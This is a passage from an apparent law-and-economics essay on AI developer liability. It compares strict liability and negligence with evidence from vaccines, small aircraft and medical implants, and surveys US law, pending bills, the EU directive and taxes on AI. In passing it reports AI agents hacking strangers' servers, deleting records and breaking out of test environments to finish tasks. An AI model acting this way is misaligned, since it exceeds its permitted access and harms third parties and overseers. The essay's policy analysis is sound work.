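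The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Lederle cut the price of its vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) by 52 per cent. With the new tax of $4.56 a dose added, the vaccine was still 13 per cent cheaper than in 1986. If both percentages start from the 1986 price, that price was about $11.70, and the tax offset three-quarters of the cut. New lawsuits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989.

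This compares one product before and after a law, with no similar product unaffected by the law. The figures also come from a manufacturer that wanted the scheme to continue and warned that lawsuits could return to their earlier level if it failed. Still, prices and lawsuits fell together, as expected if liability had been a large part of the price.

Whether liability drove manufacturers out is less clear. Danzon and Pereira analysed companies' exits from American vaccine markets and found support for the view that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed to them. A company that has already built a factory can cover the cost of making another dose at a low price, and a rival that cannot recover its own fixed costs at that price will leave. Some vaccines might have ended up with one or two suppliers whatever the courts did.

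Even a small drop in vaccination would mostly have meant losing vaccinations that were worth their risks. Vaccination was close to compulsory, so demand should not have depended much on price. But LSU Law Center notes that liability losses had put vaccines beyond the reach of poor patients and many health departments. In the $2 example, the first tasks to disappear are those that buyers value least, whereas a poor family may be unable to pay for a vaccine that its child needs as much as any other child. Vaccinating that child against diphtheria or whooping cough also protects other people, and the vaccine has no substitute.

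Philipson, Sun and Goldman make a more general argument against liability for medicines. If the drug regulator already requires more safety research than the threat of lawsuits would prompt, liability raises prices without making medicines safer, so limiting damages could make society better off. This resembles the case in which no precaution works. The argument is weaker where buyers underestimate a product's risks, as in Shavell's restaurant example.

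### Small aircraft

In 1978 American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft, the kind that private pilots, flying schools and businesses use. In 1994 they shipped 928, according to *General Aviation* (2001) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Over roughly the same period, manufacturers' annual liability costs rose from $24m to more than $200m, according to Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA* (2005). Cessna, the largest maker of piston-engine aircraft, stopped producing them in 1986, and its chairman blamed lawsuits alone.

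Most of these lawsuits seem to have concerned harm that manufacturers could not have prevented. Beech, another manufacturer, reviewed 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had attributed none of them to a defect in design or manufacture. Beech won most of the resulting cases but spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. GAO found that pilot error caused more than two-thirds of accidents.

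Owners also fly the same aircraft for decades. During the eight years Cessna made no piston aircraft, it still spent almost $25m a year on lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old aircraft. Stopping production could not reduce claims over aircraft it had already sold. A developer that has published a model's weights would be in the same position.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. Pilots kept flying older aircraft, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some bought homebuilt planes, which have more accidents and more fatal accidents. If these estimates are right, liability prevented the sale of aircraft that would have made flying safer.

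Liability probably did not cause the whole fall in sales, however. GAO's experts thought it had played a large part, but they also mentioned two recessions, the cost of owning an aircraft and a loss of interest in flying. Others blamed a glut of aircraft from the late 1970s. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, accepted that lawsuits had probably hurt the industry, but warned against using its decline as a test of how lawsuits affect business in general.

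The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 provides some evidence on the dispute. It bars most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft that is more than 18 years old, though each replacement part starts its own 18-year period. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, still only 16 per cent of the 1978 figure. GAO's experts rated the act as the most important cause of the recovery, followed by a strong economy and shared-ownership schemes for business aircraft. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25 per cent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. The act gave manufacturers little reason to lower that price, because it does not limit their liability for a new aircraft during its first 18 years.

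### What owners did when they could no longer sue

The act did make a more precise experiment possible. A law that reduces liability normally changes the behaviour of both sellers and buyers, so it is hard to tell which of them caused any change in accidents. But as Alexander Tabarrok explained in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), manufacturers had built the affected aircraft long ago and no longer controlled them, so only owners and pilots could respond.

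Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft and followed their accidents from 1982 to 2003. They compared aircraft over and under 18 years old before and after the act, allowing for each aircraft's age, model and year of manufacture. They then checked the result in several ways:

| Comparison | Change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
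| Aircraft over 18, before and after the act, relative to newer ones | 11.2% lower |
| Aircraft that turned 18 after the act | 11.6% lower |
| Aircraft aged 19 compared with those aged 17 | About 15% lower, but could be chance |
| A pretend act in 1987 | Slightly higher, but could be chance |

The last test matters because accidents might have fallen at 18 years for some reason unrelated to the law, but they did not do so before 1994. Marginal Revolution gives the published study's estimate as a fall of about 13.6 per cent. The 11 per cent estimate, applied to the accidents of 1993, implies about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year.

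Owners who had lost the right to sue took more care, for example by wearing seat belts and filing flight plans more often. They also flew less. The share of aircraft still in use fell by about 5 per cent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67 per cent from a low starting point. The data on flying cover only two years after the act, and the fall in average hours flown could be due to chance.

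Shavell's model predicts this response. The flights that ended were probably among those least worth their risks, since owners gave them up once they had to bear more of the risk themselves. But the study measures how liability affects victims, so it doesn't show how many fewer aircraft manufacturers sold because of liability.

Rodriguez reports that insurance premiums for some maintenance shops and flying schools tripled after the act, as lawyers turned to suing businesses that it often did not protect. Limiting an AI developer's liability might similarly lead victims to sue the businesses that use its agents.

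### Medical implants and new products

Companies several steps away from the patient can also respond to liability by withdrawing. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers, such as plastics, for medical implants. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Innovation in implants fell substantially, while the number of polymer patents did not change significantly.

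The basic model would predict a smaller fall in innovation. Suppose the polymer in an implant sells for $5 and adds $3 of expected damages. The supplier should charge $8, and hardly anyone paying for surgery would notice. A large fall in innovation suggests that the risk was difficult to price. A supplier that earns a few dollars from each implant may well refuse the business rather than accept a small chance of a ruinous judgment. The implant's maker and the patient then lose far more than the supplier saves.

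Developers that sell access to general-purpose models may be in a similar position. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model might pay the developer a few cents per patient, much less than the tool is worth. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will give up services like this, and the implant study supports his concern better than the history of waivers that Ball cites. But the study counts innovations without measuring their quality, so some of the lost implants might have done more harm than good.

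Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* combined lawsuit records with records of new products from leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over one kind of device, both the companies sued and others making the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and companies did not file fewer patents. They seem to have kept inventing while releasing fewer products, which is a change in activity level.

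It is harder to say whether that decline was a loss. Lawsuits often follow news that a device is dangerous, and that news would discourage doctors and patients from choosing similar devices even if nobody had to pay damages. If the devices were dangerous, releasing fewer of them may have been right.

Liability can also increase innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, examined research spending and new products at manufacturing companies. Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level of these costs, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research into products than into ways of making them, as one would expect if companies were looking for safer designs.

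Viscusi and Moore used only five years of data, from 1980 to 1984. Companies that do more research may also sell newer and riskier products, which would produce some of the same pattern even if liability had no effect on research. The result supports Weil's argument that liability encourages developers to look for better precautions, provided there are some to find. But in the $2 example damages make up half the price, which would be very high for most manufacturers. Based on Viscusi and Moore's estimates, liability at that level would probably reduce innovation.

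### How far AI resembles these industries

The injured people in these studies were mostly employees, patients and pilots, who had some dealings with the business the law made liable. They could accept lower wages in return for compensation, or pay a higher price for a safer product. A lawyer for an association of aircraft owners said of its members' accidents, "There are no strangers, no fare-paying passengers." By contrast, the breaches of 2026 harmed organisations that had no part in the tests.

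This difference strengthens the case for strict liability for AI. Informed aircraft buyers would have allowed for the risk of a crash anyway, so much of what liability added to the price was legal costs. Losses to strangers, however, do not affect what buyers will pay. The difference also makes victims of AI less likely than the miners to take extra risks in the expectation of compensation.

Vaccine makers could spread expected damages over doses, and employers could spread them over wages. AI companies could spread them over tokens or subscriptions, but these track the risk much less closely. Earlier industries also had known accident rates. Fishback and Kantor use records of about 2 deaths, 10 permanent injuries and 120 temporary ones a year for every 1,000 manufacturing workers. With figures like these, an insurer in New Jersey in 1911 could expect to pay $8.81 a worker. Nobody has comparable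 figures for AI agents. Trout cites evidence that insurers charge extra when they are uncertain about a risk, so the first premiums for AI may be higher than the expected harm.

A crash also leaves a wreck that can be identified by its serial number, but harm caused by AI agents can be harder to trace. Even OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

Customers have alternatives to AI agents, as they did to new aircraft but not to the whooping cough vaccine. A pilot could keep an old plane or build one, and a business facing a higher price for agents could use a foreign service, a downloaded model or its own staff. The aircraft study suggests counting accidents involving substitutes before crediting a liability rule with reducing harm. However, Anthropic's hacking exercise showed that an older AI model is not always more dangerous than a newer one, so a rule that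 slowed the move to new models might sometimes reduce the risk.

AI also changes much faster than aircraft or coal mining did. An aircraft built in 1976 had much the same design in 1994, which allowed Helland and Tabarrok to hold manufacturers' safety efforts constant. Fishback's coal data cover 27 years in which the industry changed slowly. In Anthropic's simulations, rates of misconduct changed sharply within a few releases. A premium based on last year's model could be several times too high or too low, and a study covering several years would have to separate the effect of liability from the effect of new models.

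The aircraft act still suggests a way to measure the effect on AI deployment directly. If a law covered agents but not chatbots, researchers could compare the two to estimate its effect on deployment as well as on safety research. Developers would have to release their prices, the features they had withdrawn and the number of tasks of each kind, over a period short enough that the models changed little. Researchers would also need data from companies that run downloaded models, to see whether the missing tasks had stopped or moved to those companies.

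## Does present law make developers pay for harm that care could not prevent?

A new rule of strict liability would change little if courts already made developers pay for harm that care could not prevent. Dickinson Wright found no federal statute on liability for AI agents as of November 2026, so liability in the United States depends mostly on rules that judges developed for explosives, drugs, cars and other hazards. These rules differ in what a victim has to prove. In the example of the $2 task, the required proof determines whether a careful developer, for whom no further precaution would help, pays the full $2 a task, part of it or nothing.

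### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous activities*, of which blasting is the standard example. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the current edition of a summary of the law that judges often follow, sets two main conditions. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The previous edition treated uncommonness as one of six factors to weigh.

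The first condition nearly describes residual harm, which is why several lawyers want to apply the rule to AI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, starts from developers' own statements that their models are getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. If so, some risk to other people's computers will remain whatever developers do, just as some risk of flying debris remains with dynamite. Porcaro would let victims recover the whole loss from either the company that hosts a model or the customer that uses it. Judges and juries would then not have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

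Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that the rule suits AI because AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. Weil relies more on the worst case. He thinks that if a court is persuaded that advanced AI might cause human extinction, it should treat training and deploying such AI as abnormally dangerous. He accepts that this would extend existing law significantly.

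The 2026 breaches support this argument less than they seem to. Porcaro calls the Hugging Face breach a perfect example, but he also points out that OpenAI was testing the model with few safeguards, which suggests negligence. To satisfy the first condition, a victim would have to show that a serious risk would have remained even if OpenAI had isolated the test properly and acted on the early alarms.

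The rule also covers only physical harm, which in the Restatement means injury to people or damage to land and tangible objects. Porcaro acknowledges that financial loss and stolen data have traditionally fallen outside it, though he thinks courts might extend the rule to hacks with physical effects. It might therefore cover a hospital whose equipment fails after an agent's attack, but not the stranger in the $2 example, a company that loses $200,000 because an agent deletes its records.

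Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things, according to Ramakrishnan. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Supreme Court of Oregon held that the danger must lie in the activity itself, not in improper use, and the Restatement applies the same reasoning to gun sales. A developer that publishes a model's weights resembles a gun seller, while one that runs the model on its own servers is more like a blasting company, especially when it is testing the model for its own purposes. But isolation also works best during testing, so the rule seems to fit developers most naturally where care can do most to remove the risk.

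A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and not to ones like sending emails quickly. Ramakrishnan asks how a court would classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software. He thinks it could decide only by weighing the danger of each ability against the reasons for releasing it, which negligence already requires. The objection is fair, but a court would need to classify each capability only once, whereas under negligence it must judge each defendant's conduct. A bigger drawback is that the narrower version would miss much of the harm that care cannot prevent, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, which takes no exotic ability.

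### What happens when a dangerous activity becomes common

The second condition would cause more trouble as AI spreads. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) shows how broadly American law interprets "common". The Restatement counts an activity as common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving. An activity that only one company carries out can also be common if its effects are everywhere, as with a gas company whose pipes run under every street. Courts have described operating a dam, storing petroleum, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks as common, though they have disagreed about others, such as spraying pesticides.

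If most businesses use the most advanced models, the activity would therefore not be uncommon just because only a few companies train them. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, including foreign ones, which would make it harder to call those capabilities unusual.

Shavell objects that the number of people who do something dangerous has no bearing on whether each of them should pay for the damage. If one person should be strictly liable because his activity endangers the neighbours, the same argument applies to each person when many take up the activity. American law would instead excuse them all from strict liability. The mistake also grows as the activity spreads, because accidents happen more often.

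Suppose that demand for agents in the $2 task example starts at a tenth of its full size. Strict liability would cut the number of tasks from 800,000 to 600,000 a year and raise net welfare by $0.2m. At full demand the gain would be $2m a year, but by then a court might consider agents common and switch to negligence, under which developers would not pay for residual harm.

Shavell traced the condition that an activity be uncommon to the first *Restatement of Torts*, published in 1938. He concluded that its advisers had invented the condition, because neither the case law nor the legal writing of the time supported it. He suspects they wanted a convenient way to limit strict liability. He would drop the condition and require only that the activity be dangerous. Courts that shared Ramakrishnan's worry about external benefits might still want some way to spare useful activities from strict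 liability, but whether an activity is common is a poor guide to whether it benefits others. Shavell lists fireworks as a common activity, while a rare medical procedure might save many lives.

He found no other country with a similar condition. That does not mean that other countries would make AI developers strictly liable:

- In England, strict liability for dangerous things that escape from someone's land comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). In the *Cambridge Water* case of 1994, the House of Lords said that a tannery could not escape liability merely because its use of chemicals was common in the trade. The tannery still won, because it could not reasonably have foreseen that its chemicals would pollute the water supply. A developer might say the same about behaviour that nobody predicted, and English courts have in any case confined the rule to harm to land.
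- In France, people are strictly liable for damage done by things under their control, and the leading case concerned a delivery truck. But the rule applies to physical objects, and it is unclear whether a model running on a server would count as one.
- In Germany, the legislature decides which activities carry strict liability, and the general rule in the civil code requires fault.

### Product liability

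Someone injured by a product can also sue its maker under *product liability*, which does not exclude common activities. Courts have begun to allow such claims over AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the company behind a chatbot proceed.

Product liability is only partly strict, though lawyers often call it strict. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack and explodes, the maker pays however careful its inspections were, because the bottle departed from its intended design. This rule therefore covers harm that care could not prevent. If every bottle is too thin, the claim concerns the design, and the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that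 in 1998 the Restatement on product liability moved design claims to a test that weighs risk against usefulness, which is much closer to negligence.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so misbehaviour looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect. When no precaution works, no safer design exists, so the victim's claim fails and the price of a task stays at $2. Once the monitoring tool that halves the risk is available, leaving it out may be a design defect, but a developer that uses it still pays nothing for the remaining accidents. In both cases the result is the same as under negligence.

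A victim could argue that the safer alternative was to sell no agent at all. According to the Restatement, courts have generally let legislatures and regulators decide whether widely used but dangerous products, such as alcohol and firearms, should be on the market. Courts can make an exception for a manifestly unreasonable design, but only if the product is very dangerous and nearly useless.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a way the Restatement might make developers pay for harm that care could not prevent. The Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. A manufacturer designs an ordinary safety device to meet physical specifications, so a passenger may be hurt even though the device worked as intended. AI developers instead state their safety objectives as outcomes, such as not crashing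 or filtering out harmful content. Every crash then counts as a malfunction, even if nobody could have prevented it.

Geistfeld thinks this is a mistake and calls it a "perfection tax", because it penalises safety measures for being less than perfect. In the $2 example, a developer that had told its agents never to delete a stranger's records would pay for every deletion that still happened. That is the right charge for controlling activity level, but it would depend on how the developer had described its aims, so a developer could reduce it by promising less. Courts have not settled whether to read the Restatement this way for AI.

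Product liability also has limits that matter for how much AI is deployed. According to Ramakrishnan, it may not cover some cases, including publishing a model's weights and using a model inside the company, since it normally concerns products that a business sells or distributes. This limit could defeat a claim over the Hugging Face breach. Ramakrishnan also notes that courts usually do not hold the maker of a sound component liable when another company builds it into a defective product, partly because the maker could not insure against every possible use. A developer could make the same argument when someone else builds its model into an agent.

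### Can a court condemn the decision to release?

Developers would be liable in negligence for some harm that precautions could not prevent if a court found that a careful developer would not have released the model. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could find this, relying on Gilles's point that lawyers can describe many risky decisions as matters of either care or activity.

But under the Restatement, a judge may dismiss, on grounds of public policy, a claim that merely manufacturing a product was negligent. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers do not have to check whether their customers have a driving licence. These rulings mostly protect sellers from claims about what customers do, which differ from claims about an agent that acts against its user's wishes. Ramakrishnan expects few judges to dismiss a case about a model that stole someone's property. But the authorities he cites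 concern drugs and a cricket ground, so his prediction about AI is untested.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another case about a teenager's suicide, OpenAI said in its answer to the complaint that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, that the model passed, and that it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. This would be no defence under strict liability, but under negligence the family would bear the loss if a jury believed it.

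Even a careless developer may not have to pay for all the harm it causes. Under the *economic-loss rule*, people who lose only money often cannot recover it through a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend developers' duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That would help someone whose money an AI agent stole, but they would still need to prove that the developer was careless, or persuade a jury to infer it from the malfunction.

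### Blaming the AI

Several recent rules prevent companies from arguing in defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The statute leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. It also does not remove the need to prove fault where a claim requires it, so a developer facing such a claim can still argue that it was careful.

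Other law supports the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline liable for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Dickinson Wright notes that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The firm's summary, that whoever uses the tool is responsible for what it does, overstates the liability, because a careful user pays nothing under negligence.

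An employer, by contrast, pays when an employee negligently injures someone at work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised the employee. Some scholars would treat AI systems similarly, making companies liable for a system's "negligent" acts. Ramakrishnan points out that such proposals amount to strict liability for the company, though they use the language of negligence. If a program is only an instrument, existing agency law gives these proposals little support.

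Hacking statutes also do not cover some of this harm. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but generally only if someone gained access intentionally. According to Dickinson Wright, that is hard to show when a company had no idea what its agent was doing. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's own hacking statute.

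Florida's attorney general has asked a court for, among other things, an injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. The injunction would directly reduce the company's activity level, which damages cannot do, and it would apply even if no victim sued. But the state is relying partly on consumer protection law and the claim that OpenAI has been reckless, not on a general rule that developers pay for unavoidable harm.

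### Bills before Congress and the states

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after a series of breaches by AI agents. Developers and operators of agents would face criminal and civil liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). That sounds like strict liability, as does the principle Hawley invokes in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that whoever breaks something pays for it.

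The bill's conditions are narrower. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. A developer with reasonable safeguards would therefore not be liable for breaches those safeguards failed to stop. The bill could still reduce deployment if executives feared prison for misjudging what a court would consider reasonable. State attorneys general could also sue to block an offence.

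An earlier bill goes further. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products. It offers four kinds of claim against developers:

| Claim | What the victim must prove, apart from causation | Who bears the harm that remains after due care |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | Lack of reasonable care, and usually a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk | The victim |
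| Inadequate warning | That the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and that a reasonable warning would have reduced it | The victim |
| Broken promise | That the system did not match an explicit promise about it | The developer |
| Defective condition | That the system was unreasonably dangerous at the time of sale or distribution | The developer, even if it took "all possible care" |

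Whether the last claim would make developers liable for harm that care could not prevent depends on what counts as a defective condition, which the bill does not define. If judges asked whether a safer design existed, the claim would add little to the first one. If they asked what people reasonably expect of a product, an agent that broke into a stranger's server would probably count as defective. The bill also defines a system's design to include its unexpected behaviour, so developers could argue that victims of such behaviour must meet the stricter conditions of a design claim.

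Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), compared AI with a defective toy car that injures a child. The comparison is ambiguous in the same way. The maker of a toy with a loose wheel pays however careful it was, but the maker of a toy with a risky design usually pays only if it could have designed a safer one.

In other ways the bill would act more like a charge on deployment than present law does. It covers financial losses, so a company could sue if an agent deleted its records. It would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract, and if a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business using the system could have to pay instead. But the defective-condition claim depends on sale or distribution, so it would not clearly cover a model that escaped during internal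 testing. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that states could adopt stronger protections, since the bill would override only conflicting state law.

Two state proposals would go further than present law. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 would make developers pay for an AI system's wrongful conduct even if they had been careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for legislators to adopt, would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced AI models, but only for catastrophes. It would not change the price in the $2 example, because a $200,000 accident is not a catastrophe. It would mainly affect whether developers build or release very powerful models.

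### What the American Law Institute may recommend

Judges may pay more attention to the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, than to bills that have not passed. In October 2024, the Institute's council approved a project to draft principles for AI (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The Institute is drafting principles rather than a Restatement because there are still too few cases to restate. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the project, says it aims to work out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026) reported in May that the work was unfinished but that preliminary drafts were already influencing legal discussion.

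The project's scope limits what it could do about agents. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project will concentrate on bodily injury and property damage, although the Institute may consider a broader approach later. Geistfeld's fellow reporter, Ramakrishnan, defends negligence as the main rule for developers, and Geistfeld has criticised the version of product liability that would make developers pay for unavoidable failures. The Institute need not adopt their views, but it seems unlikely to recommend general strict liability.

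Another option is to recommend strict liability for some uses. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation each suit different applications. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would decide by asking what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Under his test, strict liability would not suit an AI financial adviser because the remaining risk is that markets fall. The adviser cannot control that, and insurers cannot cover it because many clients lose money at once.

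For misbehaviour, the difficult question in Logue's test is who can reduce the risk. A developer with no effective precaution could still reduce the harm by running fewer tasks. If that counts, the test would often support strict liability. If only precautions count, strict liability would tend to fail the test in the same case where, in Shavell's model, it is most useful for controlling scale.

### The European Union

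The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to prove carelessness or identify a safer design. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one when it seems likely.

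The directive therefore comes closer than American design law to making manufacturers pay for residual harm. But it gives them a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may, within limits, keep or adopt rules that remove this defence.

In 2001 the English High Court distinguished defects that nobody could have discovered from defects that nobody could have prevented, in a case under the original directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags were infected. The judge held the suppliers liable. He reasoned that the defence for undiscoverable defects no longer applied once people knew of the risk, even though the suppliers could not have avoided it. Later English judges have disagreed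 with part of his approach, and have allowed courts to consider whether a risk was avoidable when deciding whether a product was defective.

If European courts follow the 2001 reasoning, developers could rely on the defence for a failure that nobody had imagined, but not for kinds of misbehaviour that their own researchers have already described, such as agents that break out of their test environments to finish a task. Discovering a new kind of failure would then expose every developer to liability for it, which might give developers another reason not to look for new failures.

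The directive's main weakness as a cost on deploying AI is that only individuals can claim compensation. They can recover for injury and for damage to their property or data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. Companies such as Hugging Face have to rely on national law, which in Germany generally means proving fault. A separate proposal on AI liability, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025, would only have made fault easier to prove. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may include some published models.

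In the $2 example, all the harm falls on companies, so the directive would add nothing to the price. But individuals could instead suffer a fifth of the harm, or 40 cents a task, in forms that the directive covers. If they always claimed and the defence never succeeded, the price would rise from $2 to $2.40 and buyers would choose 7.6 million tasks, compared with 8 million under negligence and 6 million if developers paid for all the harm. Net welfare would rise by about $0.7m, roughly a third of the gain from full strict liability.

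## Would a tax, a licence or a compensation fund control scale better?

If courts do not make developers pay for harm that care could not prevent, governments could limit the scale of AI in other ways. They could tax tasks or computing power, cap or license releases, or charge the industry for a fund that compensates victims. Shavell has also proposed making injurers pay damages to the state. Each method requires different knowledge and sends the money to different people:

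| Method | What the authority must know | When developers pay | Who receives the money | Does a safer system cost its developer less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The actual loss and who caused it | After an accident | The victim | Yes |
| Tax on tasks or computing power | The expected harm per unit | With each task or training run | The state | Only if the rate depends on safety |
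| Cap on use | The expected harm and what the tasks are worth | When they buy permits, if the state sells them | The state, or developers if permits are free | No |
| Licence tied to insurance | The worst harm a model could do | Before release | The insurer, which pays victims | Yes, if the insurer can judge the risk |
| Compensation fund | Victims' total losses | Whenever the levy falls due | Victims, including those who cannot trace the accident | Usually not |
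| Damages paid to the state | The actual loss and who caused it | After an accident | The state | Yes |

### Taxes on tasks or computing power

A tax of $2 a task leads to the right output in the basic example, and developers would owe it even if no victim ever sued. Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, prefers liability for AI, partly because victims can often trace harm to a particular system. He also says in the AXRP interview that a government can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne because every tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks.

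That difference matters less if developers cannot lower the risk, since none would deserve a lower rate for being careful. But some kinds of task would still be more dangerous than others.

Computing power is probably the closest equivalent in AI to a tonne of carbon as something to tax. Suppose the government charged $2 for every 100,000 tokens, the amount an average task uses. If developers then halved the tokens needed for each task, the tax would fall to $1 a task, but agents would delete as many records per task as before. If production still cost $2 a task, the price would be $3, buyers would choose 7 million tasks and net welfare would be $17.5m, compared with $16m under negligence and $18m under a tax on tasks.

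Taxes on electricity are even less closely tied to the harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data centres' electricity use. They expect such taxes to encourage more efficient computing, perhaps without reducing the number of data centres. That could help neighbours with high electricity bills, but it would do little about misbehaviour. Companies might also move their computing abroad to escape an electricity tax, whereas a tax on tasks sold within the country would still apply.

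Faivre and Cen also point out practical advantages of a tax. Companies already file tax returns, governments already audit them, and the revenue could pay for AI oversight. Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills can need more votes to overcome a filibuster. But not every AI tax would affect scale. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, which would not make additional tasks more expensive.

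### When developers know more than the government

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with a safety standard that every firm must meet. Each firm knows how much harm its own accidents would do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry. The regulator therefore sets the standard that would be best for a firm of average danger, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

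Under liability, each firm acts on what it knows about itself, but it may not expect to pay for all the harm it causes. It minimises x + p(x) × s × min(h, y), where s is the chance that a victim sues and y is the firm's assets, rather than the full social cost, x + p(x)h. Shavell found that regulation does better than liability if victims rarely sue, firms have few assets or firms are similar, and that liability does better otherwise.

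His model covers only care, but scale involves a similar choice. Take the earlier example with two kinds of task, whose expected harms are $1 and $3, and suppose that only developers can tell them apart:

| Rule | Charge on a safer task | Charge on a more dangerous task | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $0 | $32.0m |
| Strict liability, developers pay for all the harm | $1 | $3 | $37.0m |
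| Strict liability, developers pay for half the harm | $0.50 | $1.50 | $35.75m |
| Tax of $2 | $2 | $2 | $36.0m |
| Strict liability for half the harm, plus a tax of $1 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $36.75m |

Strict liability alone is better than the $2 tax if developers expect to pay for more than about 55 per cent of the harm. When they pay for half, using both is better than either alone, and the tax needs to be only $1. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about care. If liability is reasonably effective, it is best combined with a looser safety standard than regulation would need on its own, because the threat of damages makes the more dangerous firms exceed the standard.

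He also considered a danger that the regulator understands better than firms do. If firms underestimate it, regulation can correct their mistake. Weil thinks that in AI, developers mostly know more than any agency. But an agency that tested every company's models might notice a flaw common to all of them.

### Caps, licences and delay

A cap of 6 million tasks a year would raise the price to $4, just as a $2 tax does. Developers would still produce each task for $2, so they would keep the $2 difference, or $12m a year, unless the government sold the permits. To choose the cap, the government would have to know how much tasks were worth to buyers as well as how much harm they did. If agents improved and every task became worth $2 more, buyers would choose 8 million tasks under the tax, which is the number that maximises net welfare, at $32m. With the cap still at 6 million, net welfare would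 be $30m, no better than under negligence with no cap.

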